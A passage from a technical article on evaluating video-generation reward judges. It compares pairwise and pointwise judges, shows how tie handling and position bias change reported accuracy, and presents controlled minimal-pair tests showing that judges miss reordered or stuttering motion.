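| Worst | C | A | B |

Pairwise judgments can form a cycle if the video that wins on more dimensions wins overall. For example, video A can beat B on aesthetics and plausibility, B can beat C on aesthetics and fidelity, and C can beat A on fidelity and plausibility, each by two dimensions to one. A pointwise judge avoids such cycles, but computing its overall score requires deciding how much an advantage on one dimension offsets a disadvantage on another.

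Developers can count these cycles without running any more comparisons. If every comparison has a winner and clip i wins nᵢ of them, the number of three-clip cycles is

G(G − 1)(G − 2)/6 − Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1)/2

If a judge ranks eight clips consistently, none of the 56 possible groups of three forms a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If all its verdicts are coin flips, an average of 14 groups do. A count near 14 during post-training would mean that the judge can barely distinguish the clips, even though GRPO still turns its verdicts into full-sized advantages.

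## How is a judge checked against human labels, and which kind agrees better?

To check a judge, researchers run it on labelled pairs it didn't train on and count how often its verdict matches the human label. They count ties in several ways but often give the resulting metrics the same name, so two "accuracy" figures may not be comparable.

### One judge, several accuracies

Suppose a pointwise judge scores both clips in ten pairs. The table lists the human label for each pair, the judge's score for clip A minus its score for clip B, and the verdicts under three rules. The higher score always wins under the first rule, while the other two count a small enough gap as a tie.

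| Pair | Human label | Score gap (A − B) | Higher score wins | Tie if gap is under 0.25 | Tie if gap is under 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +2.0 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | +1.2 | A | A | A |
| 3 | B | −1.5 | B | B | B |
| 4 | B | +0.8 | A | A | A |
| 5 | B | −0.6 | B | B | B |
| 6 | A | +0.3 | A | A | Tie |
| 7 | A | −0.2 | B | Tie | Tie |
| 8 | Tie | +0.1 | A | Tie | Tie |
| 9 | Tie | −0.4 | B | B | Tie |
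| 10 | Tie | +0.5 | A | A | Tie |
| Matches | | | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Accuracy without ties leaves out the three pairs that people labeled ties. If the judge always picks the clip with the higher score, it agrees with people on five of the remaining seven pairs, or 71%.

Three-way accuracy counts all ten pairs, and the judge has to match the human label of A, B or tie. The accuracy is 50%, 60% or 70%, depending on the threshold. Three of the ten labels are ties, so a judge that never calls a tie can't score above 70%.

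"Accuracy with ties" usually means three-way accuracy, but researchers choose the tie threshold differently. Some fix it in advance, and others report whichever threshold gives the best result, which here is 70%.

Researchers also have to decide how to score a pair when the judge calls a tie and people don't, as in pair 7 with a threshold of 0.25. Among the seven pairs with a human winner, counting that tie as an error gives 5/7, or 71%. Half credit gives 79%, and dropping the pair gives 5/6, or 83%. Dropping such pairs favours a judge that calls a tie whenever a pair is hard. So these ten pairs of scores can give several agreement rates, from 50% to 83%.

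### How a score gap becomes a tie

A judge like VideoReward almost never gives two clips exactly the same score, so a tie has to be defined as a score gap below some threshold. For the *VideoGen-RewardBench* leaderboard, KwaiVGI, a research group at the video company Kuaishou, tries every possible threshold for each judge on the benchmark's own labels and reports the highest three-way accuracy.

One of the thresholds in that search is larger than every gap, which makes every pair a tie, so no judge can score below the share of ties in the labels. On motion quality, four of the five leaderboard entries range from 49.6% to 61.0% without ties, but all four score between 59.03% and 59.07% with ties. For these four, the best threshold evidently did little better than calling every pair a tie. VideoReward, the fifth entry, leads the weakest of them by 25 points without ties but by only seven with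 ties.

For visual quality, the same floor is about 47.4%, which helps explain why two reports of VideoReward's score on this benchmark differ so much when ties are included. Han and colleagues report 39.8% with ties and KwaiVGI reports 59.7%, but without ties the figures are 75.3% and 75.7%. If 47.4% of the labels are ties, a judge that never calls a tie can match only the other 52.6%. Being right on 75.3% of those gives 39.6% overall, close to the reported 39.8%, so Han and colleagues probably always let the higher score win. Nearly all of the 20-point difference would then come from how ties are called.

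Tuning the threshold on the test labels can overstate a judge's agreement with them, because the threshold is fitted to the same pairs used to score the judge. In the invented table, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.55 gains matches on pairs 9 and 10 and loses the match on pair 6, a net gain of one that may not recur in the next ten pairs. A single threshold can't overfit much on 26,457 pairs, but it can on a benchmark with a few hundred, or on one small category. Even on a large benchmark, the result depends on a threshold that nobody could have chosen without the labels. A fairer procedure is to choose the threshold on separate validation pairs, freeze it, and then run the test.

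The same tie threshold doesn't suit every judge, because judges score on different scales. If one judge's scores are ten times as spread out as another's, a gap of 0.1 is only a tenth as large relative to that spread. *WorldReasonBench* avoids this problem on WorldRewardBench by having every pointwise judge give ratings from 1 to 5. It combines them using the same weights as for the human ratings and calls a tie when two totals differ by less than 0.1. If a judge rates in whole numbers, its totals change in steps of 0.1, so only equal totals tie.

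Pairwise judges can call a tie directly. *WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses votes instead of a threshold. Its judge compares videos in which the camera is supposed to follow a series of commands, such as moving forward or turning left. The method splits each pair into short chunks, usually of four commands, and the judge names a winner or a tie for each chunk. The video that wins more chunks wins overall, and the pair ties if both win the same number. With five chunks, verdicts of A, B and three ties make the pair a tie, while A and four ties make video A the winner, however slight its advantage in that one chunk.

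On 760 human-labelled pairs, this judge agreed with people more often than GPT-5.5 did, by 3.4 points on following the commands, 1.5 on appearance and 3.6 on motion. An accuracy of around 75% on 760 pairs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the lead on appearance could easily be due to chance.

### Rank correlation for single scores

If people have rated single clips, researchers can compare a pointwise judge's scores with those ratings directly. They usually report the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the clips once by human rating and once by the judge's score:

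ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of clips and d is the difference between a clip's two ranks. A ρ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Suppose people rank five clips 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Clips with equal scores share an average rank, and the calculation changes slightly.

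Spearman correlation (ρ) needs no tie threshold, and stretching or shifting the judge's scores doesn't change it. But it depends on how much the clips vary in quality, so a judge can reach a high ρ on a mixture of terrible and excellent clips and still be poor at ordering similar ones. If the judge's scores and the human scores both follow a bell curve, a ρ of 0.655 corresponds to ordering about 73% of randomly chosen pairs correctly.

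### Why whole-number scores create ties

A vision-language model that rates a clip from 1 to 5 usually outputs a single digit. Even if it used all five scores equally often, two unrelated clips would get the same score 20% of the time. If it gave 35% of clips a 3 and 40% a 4, at least 28% of pairs would tie.

*Think Before You Score* measures how often a judge gives both images in a pair the same score. Before training as a judge, Qwen3.5-9B tied on 40.9% of pairs on the GenAI-T2I benchmark and 56.6% on MMRB2-T2I. After training, it tied on 12.2% and 20.7%, respectively. The table shows accuracy on MMRB2-T2I under three rules for handling ties. The last row is calculated from the tie rates and the first row.

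| Rule for the judge's ties | Untrained model | Trained judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 59.4% | 67.9% | 8.5 points |
| Half credit | 53.5% | 63.9% | 10.4 points |
| Count as an error | About 26% | About 54% | About 28 points |

Training made the judge order images more accurately and give fewer ties. Leaving ties out of the agreement score hides the second improvement, while counting them as errors makes it account for most of the measured gain.

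Many of these ties disappear if developers use the model's probabilities instead of the digit it prints. Before printing a score, the model assigns a probability to each possible digit. The printed score normally keeps only the most likely one, while the expected value uses them all:

expected score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

Suppose the model's probabilities for the two dog clips are:

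| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Printed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.80 |
| Clip B | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.25 |

The printed scores tie, but clip B's expected score is 0.45 higher. Two expected scores are rarely identical, so comparing them removes nearly all the ties that come from rounding. A tie threshold is still necessary if people called some pairs ties, since a gap of 0.001 probably means nothing.

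The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It may also help less when a judge writes its reasoning first, because that reasoning may already determine the score. If one digit then has a probability of 0.99, the expected value is very close to that digit. Averaging the scores from several separately written assessments can restore finer differences, but it multiplies the computation.

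### Position bias

A pairwise judge's verdict may depend on which video comes first, a problem that a pointwise judge can't have. To measure this, researchers run the judge on each pair twice, swapping the order of the videos the second time. Position bias is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same position both times, which means it chose a different video after the swap. A perfectly consistent judge scores 0%, a judge that always answers "Video A" scores 100%, and one that picks at random scores about 50%.

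Han and colleagues measured position bias on two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | AesRM-Base | AesRM-CoT | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesVideo-Bench | 16.42% | 21.12% | 29.89% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10.54% | 10.76% | 10.44% |

AesRM is clearly more consistent on AesVideo-Bench, which resembles its training data. It has no advantage on GenAI-Bench, so its training doesn't seem to have made it more consistent in general. AesRM-CoT, which writes out its reasoning, was less consistent than AesRM-Base. Teaching the basic visual concepts first lowered position bias by about six points.

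Han and colleagues' formula compares the sign of the verdict before and after the swap. Read literally, it counts a pair as biased when the judge calls a tie in both orders, because both signs are zero, even though the verdicts agree. It also fails to count a pair as biased when the judge calls a win in one order and a tie in the other. This matters for judges that can call ties, such as AesRM.

The measure also doesn't separate position bias from random choice. If a judge can't distinguish two clips and picks at random, it will choose the same position in both orders about half the time, without favouring either position. Counting repeated "first" and repeated "second" choices separately would help to distinguish the two cases. A judge that repeats "first" on 15% of pairs and "second" on 1% has a strong bias, while one that repeats each on 8% is probably picking at random when it can't distinguish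 the clips. Running the judge in both orders and combining the results removes a consistent bias, but not the uncertainty.

Ordinary accuracy can almost completely hide a judge's inconsistency when the order of a pair is swapped. *Think Before You Score* tested three general vision-language models on pairs of edited images, not videos, showing each pair in both orders. The last column is calculated from the others. When a model's judgments of a pair are inconsistent, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the pair always counts as half correct in the average accuracy.

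| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reversed order | Same choice in both orders | Accuracy when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% | 59.9% | 55.9% | About 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 51.5% | 45.3% | About 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 65.8% | 74.6% | About 71% |

Qwen3.5-9B has almost the same accuracy in both orders, yet its choice changes with the order on 54.7% of pairs. The other two models are equally accurate on the pairs where their own choice stays the same, so the larger model's higher overall accuracy comes entirely from changing its choice less often. Researchers who test only one order would see a small difference in accuracy but miss the large difference in how often the models' choices change.

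### Results on WorldRewardBench

*WorldReasonBench* tests the same general models as pairwise and as pointwise judges on WorldRewardBench. The two "with ties" columns give three-way accuracy.

| Judge | Frames per video | Pairwise, with ties | Pairwise, without ties | Pointwise, with ties | Pointwise, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 63.04% | 71.36% | 53.43% | 0.565 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 1 per second | 54.39% | 62.99% | 55.84% | 0.568 |
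| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | About 10 | 67.14% | 74.35% | 57.76% | 0.655 |
| Qwen3.5-27B-Instruct | About 10 | 66.89% | 72.07% | 53.15% | 0.591 |
| Qwen3.5-27B-Thinking | About 10 | 67.74% | 73.05% | 57.85% | 0.626 |
| Qwen3.5-27B-Thinking | 4 per second | 66.90% | 72.30% | 57.83% | 0.644 |

Without ties, the small Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking is the best pairwise judge, at 74.35%, ahead of every pointwise variant. The same model also has the highest rank correlation for single videos, 0.655. With ties included, the larger Qwen3.5-27B-Thinking is the best pairwise judge. Both gaps are small, at 1.3 and 0.6 points.

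The published "without ties" accuracy must leave out pairs that the judge called a tie, as well as pairs that people called ties. GPT-5.4's three-way accuracy of 63.04% on 5,947 pairs means it matched the human label about 3,750 times. If only the human ties were dropped, its 71.36% accuracy without ties would cover roughly 5,400 pairs and require about 3,850 matches, more than it got in total. Leaving out the judge's ties raises the score of a judge that calls hard pairs ties, so three-way accuracy is the safer basis for ranking these judges.

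*WorldReasonBench* also reports pointwise accuracy without ties for Qwen3.5-27B-Thinking. The model's pairwise accuracy is 9.9 points higher than its pointwise accuracy with ties (67.74% against 57.85%) and 5.4 points higher without them (73.05% against 67.63%), so tie handling may account for nearly half of the pairwise lead. Human ties make up only about 9% of the benchmark, so a pointwise judge that often gives equal totals gets many pairs wrong where humans chose a winner.

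Gemini 3.1 Flash is an exception. With ties included, it was slightly more accurate when it rated videos separately than when it compared them. Its rank correlation is about the same as GPT-5.4's, but its pairwise accuracy is more than eight points lower. A model that rates single videos reasonably well can evidently still confuse two videos when it gets both in one input.

Extended reasoning before the answer raised the 27-billion-parameter model's three-way accuracy by 4.7 points in pointwise mode but by less than one point in pairwise mode. Asking for the three ratings in three separate calls gave no better results than asking for them together in one.

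The results also depend on the video's subject. Each cell in the next table gives pairwise accuracy without ties, then the pointwise rank correlation.

| Judge | World knowledge | Human activity | Logic | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% / 0.59 | 76.8% / 0.63 | 78.4% / 0.52 | 63.7% / 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 60.4% / 0.58 | 66.3% / 0.68 | 67.7% / 0.56 | 58.1% / 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 76.2% / 0.72 | 77.5% / 0.70 | 77.1% / 0.62 | 61.8% / 0.47 |
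| Qwen3.5-27B-Instruct | 74.2% / 0.66 | 76.1% / 0.68 | 74.5% / 0.57 | 65.2% / 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-27B-Thinking | 74.6% / 0.69 | 77.8% / 0.71 | 76.2% / 0.61 | 65.3% / 0.45 |
| Same, 4 frames per second | 74.2% / 0.71 | 74.4% / 0.70 | 75.0% / 0.60 | 66.4% / 0.53 |

The information category covers charts, diagrams, text and numbers that have to stay correct as the video changes. Nearly every judge did worst in this category in both modes. Using four frames per second raised the 27-billion-parameter model's rank correlation there from 0.45 to 0.53, perhaps because a wrong label or number can be visible only briefly. The same change made almost no difference in the other categories.

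GPT-5.4 has the highest accuracy on logic when ties are excluded. When ties are included, it scores 67.4%, below Qwen3.5-27B-Thinking's 70.2%, so which judge leads a category can depend on whether ties are included.

The pairwise advantage doesn't carry over to ranking generators. *WorldReasonBench* used a pairwise judge's verdicts to rank eleven entries. People ranked two of them, the 8-second and 12-second Sora 2 clips, fifth and sixth, while the judge ranked them first and second. The judge received only eight frames from every video, so the frames from longer clips showed more events, with bigger jumps between them, and didn't show how smoothly anything moved. *WorldReasonBench* reports a rank correlation of 0.804 with the human order, although the ranks it lists give 0.76.

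A score computed from single videos did better, with a rank correlation of 0.955. For each request, one model answers five to seven questions about the finished video, such as what happened and in what order, and a second model checks the replies against known answers. Questions about events and causes count for more. With only eleven entries, a few changes in rank can shift these correlations a lot, but the result suggests that asking specific questions can matter more than whether the judge compares videos.

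### The same features, scored separately or together

Large models differ in so many ways that the effect of comparing outputs, rather than scoring each alone, is hard to isolate. Zhang and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by training two judges that use the same frozen image network. ReinDriveGen's pairwise judge compares still crops of the same vehicle, while the pointwise judge scores each crop on its own. On the test set, the pairwise judge was right 95% of the time and the pointwise judge 91%, so comparing crops removed almost half of the errors.

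The test gives little evidence about agreement with people, however, because no human labelled the pairs. Zhang and colleagues generated the same scene three times, with a rendered guide image for every frame, every second frame or every fourth frame. They assumed that more guide images gave a better vehicle, and added stronger distortion to the crop they ranked worse.

The pointwise judge's score range may also have put it at a disadvantage. Its scores could only range from 0 to 1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula even the largest possible difference gave the higher-scored video only a 73% probability of being preferred. The training loss was therefore at least 0.31 on every pair, including pairs the judge already ordered correctly, which pushed scores towards 0 and 1. Without that limit, the gap between the two judges might have been smaller.

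### Why comparing may help

The simplest explanation is that small differences are easier to detect side by side. A pointwise judge has to score clips of dogs, cars and cooking on the same scale, while a pairwise judge only has to detect that the dog jumps in one clip and not in the other. ReinDriveGen supports this explanation because both of its judges used the same image features. *Think Before You Score* also supports it with a result on images. Untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored 66.1% on GenAI-T2I, apparently by comparing images directly, but 58.9% when it rated each image alone, even with the pairs it tied excluded.

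The two comparisons for Qwen3.5-27B-Thinking suggest that rounding explains another part of the difference. Using expected scores in pointwise mode would show how much of the difference comes from printed numbers and how much from judging each clip on its own.

WorldRewardBench derives its pairs from human ratings of single videos, which should have favoured pointwise judges. The pointwise judges use the same three dimensions, five-point scale and weights as the labels. The pairwise judges' instructions put reasoning first, although the other two dimensions together outweigh it in the labels. Pairwise judging still agreed better with the labels for most models, and its disadvantage makes that lead more convincing. But the annotators saw eight clips for a request together before rating them, so comparison probably influenced their ratings too.

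All the judges in the WorldRewardBench table are general models following instructions. For judges trained on preferences, the training labels can matter more than the format, since VideoReward and AesRM each did better on their own team's benchmark. On GenAI-Bench, which neither team's annotators labeled, Han and colleagues found that the pairwise AesRM-CoT reached 68.9% with ties excluded, compared with 61.2% for VideoReward's visual-quality score. Training can also make up for the disadvantage of scoring one item at a time. The finished pointwise judge in *Think Before You Score* reached 71.2% on GenAI-T2I, five points above the untrained model that apparently compared images directly.

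## What does a high benchmark score show about a judge?

High accuracy on pairs of independently generated clips shows that a judge often picks the clip people preferred, but not why. A judge that prefers clip B to clip A may have detected that the dog catches the ball in B, or it may have responded to B's colours, its camera distance, or some texture that B's generator leaves in every clip. The two clips differ in all these ways at once, and the human label records only which clip won. Separate labels for each dimension only partly help, because the clips still differ in everything else.

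One wrong reason is that the judge recognises a popular generator's look, which wouldn't help it choose among clips from a single generator.

### Predicting the winner without watching

In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often someone could predict the human label from the names of the two generators alone. They divided a benchmark's pairs into five groups. For each group, they used the other four to count how often each generator beat each of the others, then predicted that the generator with the better record against its opponent would win each pair. This way, a pair's own label never helped to predict it.

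Suppose a benchmark compares videos from three generators. The first beats the second in 70% of their pairs and the third in 90%, and the second beats the third in 80%. If each pairing is equally common, a predictor that always picks the generator with the higher win rate will be right about 80% of the time without using the videos.

The table compares the predictor with VideoReward and with the most accurate of the nine reward models that Li and colleagues tested. The VBench 2.0 row uses human-labelled pairs from that suite, and all figures exclude ties.

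| Benchmark | Generators | Generator names alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench 2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

Two later versions of UnifiedReward beat the predictor by more than six points on GenAI-Bench. On VideoGen-RewardBench, the better of the two only matched the predictor, and on VBench 2.0, every reward model was at least 12 points behind it. VideoReward scored 50.6% on 2,494 pairs covering four of VBench 2.0's dimensions and 56.3% on a larger set of 11,029 pairs.

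The predictor has an unfair advantage over the reward models because it learns from four fifths of the benchmark's own labels, while they learned from other data. A judge using the same shortcut would also have to recognise each generator from its clips. The comparison is best read as measuring how well the generators' names predict the labels.

Generators do differ in quality, though. On VideoGen-RewardBench, Kling 1.5 won 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 won 16.8%. A perfect judge would also usually pick Kling, because its videos are usually better, and would therefore agree with the predictor most of the time. So the test shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a judge uses it.

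A judge's accuracy on the pairs where the weaker generator won would be more informative. These upsets, which the predictor gets wrong, make up roughly 22.6% of the pairs in VideoGen-RewardBench. VideoReward's 73.2% accuracy could mean that it is right 73.2% of the time on both upsets and expected results. It could also mean that it is right on 90% of the expected results and only 16% of the upsets, which would closely resemble the results of a judge that favors the stronger generator. Even a good judge would probably do somewhat worse on upsets, since wrong labels are more common among them, but a gap that large would be hard to explain that way.

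Li and colleagues do offer some direct evidence that VideoReward uses the shortcut. They compared each generator's win rate on VBench 2.0 according to people with the win rate implied by VideoReward's scores:

| Generator | According to people | According to VideoReward |
|---|---|---|
| Kling | 64.6% | 70.9% |
| Sora | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| HunyuanVideo | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| CogVideo | 28.1% | 40.9% |

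In one analysis of four video generators, Kling and CogVideo are classed as generators from VideoReward's training data and the other two as new to it. VideoReward overrates Kling and CogVideo and underrates the other two, which is what would happen if it had memorised which generators people liked. But the analysis covers only four generators, and by its own calculation the pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

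The evidence looks even weaker given the list of training generators that Liu and colleagues published, which includes two versions of Kling but no CogVideo. CogVideo appears in VideoGen-RewardBench, which is VideoReward's test set, though Li and colleagues describe it as the training data.

Poor accuracy alone could explain part of the table. A judge that guessed on every pair would give each generator a win rate of about 50%, overrating the weakest and underrating the strongest. VideoReward's accuracy on these pairs was close to chance, which could explain its high figure for CogVideo and low one for Sora. Guessing doesn't explain its figures for Kling and HunyuanVideo, which are both further from 50% than the human figures. Those two fit the idea that VideoReward favours generators represented in its training data.

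### Changing one thing at a time

A cleaner way to find out what a judge responds to is to give it two clips that differ in only one respect. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (2025) uses such pairs to test models that answer questions about videos, in a set of 55,000 multiple-choice questions called *Minimal Video Pairs*. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to judges.

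IsoVRBench starts with clips of about five seconds from the generator Wan2.2-T2V-A14B. For each original, Li and colleagues make a second clip that should be worse in a known way, so the label follows from the construction and nobody has to annotate the pair. They use eight changes, with 1,000 pairs for each:

- **Reordered segments.** They cut the clip into six segments and rearrange them so that none stays in its place. The dog might land before it jumps.
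- **Held frames.** They keep 8 to 12 frames and repeat each one until the next, which makes the movement stutter.
- **Regenerated motion.** They keep 8 or 12 frames and have the generator fill the gaps again, so the movement drifts between fixed points.
- **Edited prompt.** They change or remove one attribute in the prompt, generate a new clip from the same noise, and judge it against the original prompt.
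- **Fewer steps.** They repeat the generation with 8 sampling steps instead of 50.
- **Weaker generator (three versions).** A five-billion-parameter model continues from the original's first frame, the same model works from the prompt alone, or a 1.3-billion-parameter model does.

The three generator swaps are less controlled by design, because they change picture, motion and content together, much as the pairs in ordinary benchmarks do. The first two changes are the most controlled, because every frame in the second clip comes from the original.

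For each change, raters compared 45 pairs that differed and eight pairs of identical clips, to check that people can see the differences. They called all 64 identical pairs ties and agreed with the intended label on 347 of the other 360 (96.4%). The table gives accuracy for each change, with a judge's ties counted as errors.

| Change | Dimension | Best reward model | GPT-4.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
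| Reordered segments | Motion | 60.8% (VideoReward) | 58.9% | 100% |
| Held frames | Motion | 71.6% (VideoReward) | 64.7% | 93% |
| Regenerated motion | Motion | 84.7% (VideoReward) | 57.5% | 100% |
| Edited prompt | Text alignment | 78.9% (UnifiedReward-Flex) | 71.4% | 98% |
| Fewer steps | Visual quality | 80.5% (VideoScore) | 77.1% | 84% |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | Overall | 76.3% (VideoScore v1.1) | 69.6% | 98% |
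| Weaker generator, 5B | Overall | 89.6% (PickScore) | 85.5% | 98% |
| Weaker generator, 1.3B | Overall | 81.6% (UnifiedReward-Flex) | 76.0% | 100% |

Judges do worst on the change that people caught every time. People rated only 45 pairs, so their true accuracy could be as low as about 93%, but that is still far above VideoReward's 60.8%. On clips made with fewer steps, the best judge does about as well as people, as far as such a small number of rated pairs can show.

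Most of this is not visible in the overall averages. PickScore and UnifiedReward-Flex have similar averages over the eight changes, 69.7% and 68.4%, but PickScore is 14 points better on regenerated motion and 9.4 points worse on clips made with fewer steps. VideoReward has the highest average, 73.3%, but it scored 64.9% when the weakest generator replaced the original, 13 points lower than with the stronger 5B model. One would expect the bigger drop in quality to be easier to detect.

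### What published benchmarks predict

Li and colleagues ranked the nine reward models by accuracy on reordered segments and compared this ranking with the models' rankings on five published benchmarks. The rank correlations ran from −0.15 to +0.37, and none was statistically significant. VideoReward, the best at detecting reordering, came third, seventh and last on the three benchmarks of generated video. The two UnifiedReward models, which led VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench, were close to chance on reordered clips.

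With only nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate relationship. The blind spot also doesn't cover every temporal flaw. Accuracy on held frames had a correlation of 0.73 with VideoGen-RewardBench, which suggests that a high score there is some evidence that a judge can detect stuttering.

The result is much clearer for GenAI-Bench, which ranks the nine models in exactly the same order as the 5B generator swap does. If the two orders were unrelated, the chance of an exact match would be 1 in 362,880. A good score on GenAI-Bench therefore seems to reflect the ability to tell a stronger generator's clips from a weaker one's, which is useful for ranking generators but less relevant to post-training.

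The other two benchmarks, TemporalBench and TempCompass, are meant to test understanding of time. Li and colleagues had the judges choose the right caption for a video. TempCompass scores correlated much more strongly with accuracy on edited prompts (0.80) than with accuracy on reordered clips (0.28), so judges may be able to answer many of its questions by matching a caption to the right objects. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about video question answering, where a model can often get most of its "temporal" score from a single frame or from knowing which answers are likely.

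### More frames, and fewer ties

The judges may receive too few frames. VideoReward samples ten frames from a five-second clip, so only one or two come from each of the six segments. To test this, Li and colleagues reran the judges with 4 to 48 frames, as far as each model allowed.

Increasing the number of frames from four to the maximum raised average accuracy across the nine reward models and two general vision-language models by 4.4 points on held frames and 1.5 points on reordered segments. VideoReward gained much more, rising from about chance to 66.1% on reordering. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each lost more than six points. Too few frames can therefore explain part of VideoReward's weakness, but not the general failure.

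*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes two other ways such models fail. The model never reliably encodes some visual signals. It does encode others reliably, but its prior expectations override them. For example, a model that has learned that dogs jump before they land might treat a reordered clip as a normal leap, however many frames it receives.

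The ranking also depends on how ties are treated. Li and colleagues count a judge's tie as an error because people could see a difference between the videos. When they leave ties out, VisionReward rises from seventh to second among the nine reward models and PickScore falls from second to fifth. Only the video judges VideoReward, VideoScore2 and LiFT keep their places.

The stricter rule hurts LiFT most because it produced only ten different scores and gave 40% of all clips the same one. Two randomly chosen clips would tie 26% of the time, but the paired clips tied 61% of the time because they are so alike. Controlled pairs penalise coarse scores more heavily than ordinary benchmarks do. The general models avoided this penalty because Li and colleagues used their expected scores. If they had used the printed digits instead, Qwen3-VL-8B would have tied on about half the pairs. The use of expected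 scores may partly explain why Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4.1 are among the leaders.

A score of 50% is therefore chance level only for a judge that never ties. VisionReward's score on reordered segments rises from 27.7% to 47.4%, close to chance, when ties are dropped. Six of the nine reward models score below 50% under the strict rule, and four do when ties are dropped. VideoReward rarely ties, so its score hardly changes.

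### How well the changes isolate one property

Regenerating a clip's motion should change its movement but not its picture quality. When raters watched whole clips, however, they said the original also had better *visual* quality in 17 of the 20 pairs where they chose a winner. When shown still frames from the two clips, they preferred the original's frame in none of 17 pairs. A larger check used the frames that differed most in each of 45 clips. Raters called 41 of these pairs equal and split three to one on the other four.

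People who watch a moving clip let its motion affect how they rate its visual quality. The samples are small, but this matters for every dataset that labels visual quality and motion separately. VideoReward's guidelines define visual quality by what a still frame would show, but its annotators watched videos, so its visual-quality labels probably partly reflect motion. A judge can then earn a high visual-quality score partly by detecting bad movement, and the two dimensions are less separate than they appear in a results table.

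The changes may also leave traces that judges can detect but people can't. PickScore scores each frame separately, so it has no information about movement, yet it picked the original in 68.3% of the regenerated-motion pairs. The refilled frames came from 30 sampling steps instead of 50, and PickScore may be detecting a slight loss of detail. Such a loss could also account for part of VideoReward's 84.7% on the same pairs.

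PickScore should score 50% on reordered segments, because both clips contain the same frames. It scored 45.0%, about three standard errors too low. Reordering changes which six frames PickScore samples, and that alone seems to have shifted its accuracy by five points. VideoReward's 11-point lead over chance is larger, but not large enough to attribute entirely to detecting frame order.

Scores also depend on the strength of the change made to the clips. Li and colleagues made a milder version of one test by using 16 sampling steps instead of 8. With ties excluded, the nine judges scored between 53.8% and 69.2% on the mild version and between 48.0% and 83.4% on the strong one. Eight of them scored at least seven points higher on the strong version. An accuracy of 80% on clips with fewer steps therefore reflects both the judge and the choice of 8 steps.

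### Do reordered clips resemble real errors?

Video generators produce the frames of a short clip together, so their output doesn't normally resemble a clip that has been cut into six pieces and shuffled. Their typical mistakes are more like a ball sliding through a dog's muzzle. A judge could fail on shuffled clips because its training included nothing like them, and still catch the mistakes that generators make.

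Li and colleagues list plausibility as one of three conditions for a good test, meaning that the altered clip should look like something a generator might produce. They checked with people that the changes are visible and leave still frames intact, but those checks don't show whether a reordered clip looks like a generator's work. They also selected the 1,000 clips with the most motion for this test, in which the average pixel difference between sampled frames was at least 18.3, compared with about 12 in a typical clip. Reordering a calmer clip would be harder to see and would matter less.

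Shuffling also introduces abrupt cuts where the segments meet. People may reach 100% by spotting these cuts, without working out that the dog landed before it leapt. The same cue would help a judge that receives enough frames to cover both sides of a cut, which may be why VideoReward improved with denser sampling. The test therefore doesn't separate the ability to detect cuts from the ability to understand the order of events.

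By contrast, *GT-SVJ* (2026) presents its damaged clips as simulations of realistic, subtle defects. It describes a judge built from a video generator and trained partly on clips damaged by frame shuffling and similar changes. The method makes these changes to the compressed video, before decoding. The decoder may smooth over the joins, so the result could look more like a generator's own mistake than six pieces of finished video joined together would.

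Generators sometimes get the order of events wrong. Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, the weaker model in two of the swaps, scored 19.9% on VBench 2.0's test of motion order before any post-training. Those failures probably involve a missing or misplaced action more often than a scrambled clip, but a judge must still take some account of order to penalise them. Failing on reordered clips is good evidence that a judge makes little use of order, but we can't reliably estimate from it how many real mistakes the judge will miss.

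Even if a model passed, it would be unclear how it recovered the order of the frames. Rahman points out that a model might infer the order from the pictures or read it from its positional encoding, the numbers that mark each frame's place in the input. Shuffle tests can establish that a task depends on order, but not which of these two sources the model used.

### When the experts change

Controlled pairs depend very little on personal taste, since nearly everyone prefers a smooth clip to a stuttering one. Most of the qualities people want a judge to assess are less clear-cut, and a high score on those may mean only that the judge has learned one group's standards.

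Han and colleagues tested judges on their own AesVideo-Bench, the visual-quality labels of VideoGen-RewardBench, and GenAI-Bench. The table gives accuracy with ties excluded for the last two benchmarks. AesVideo-Bench has almost no ties.

| Judge | AesVideo-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench, visual quality | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, visual-quality score | 52.89% | 75.30% | 61.19% |
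| AesRM-Base | 68.86% | 51.55% | 67.44% |
| AesRM-CoT | 69.41% | 59.65% | 68.89% |
| LAION Aesthetic Predictor | 56.17% | 65.14% | 58.30% |

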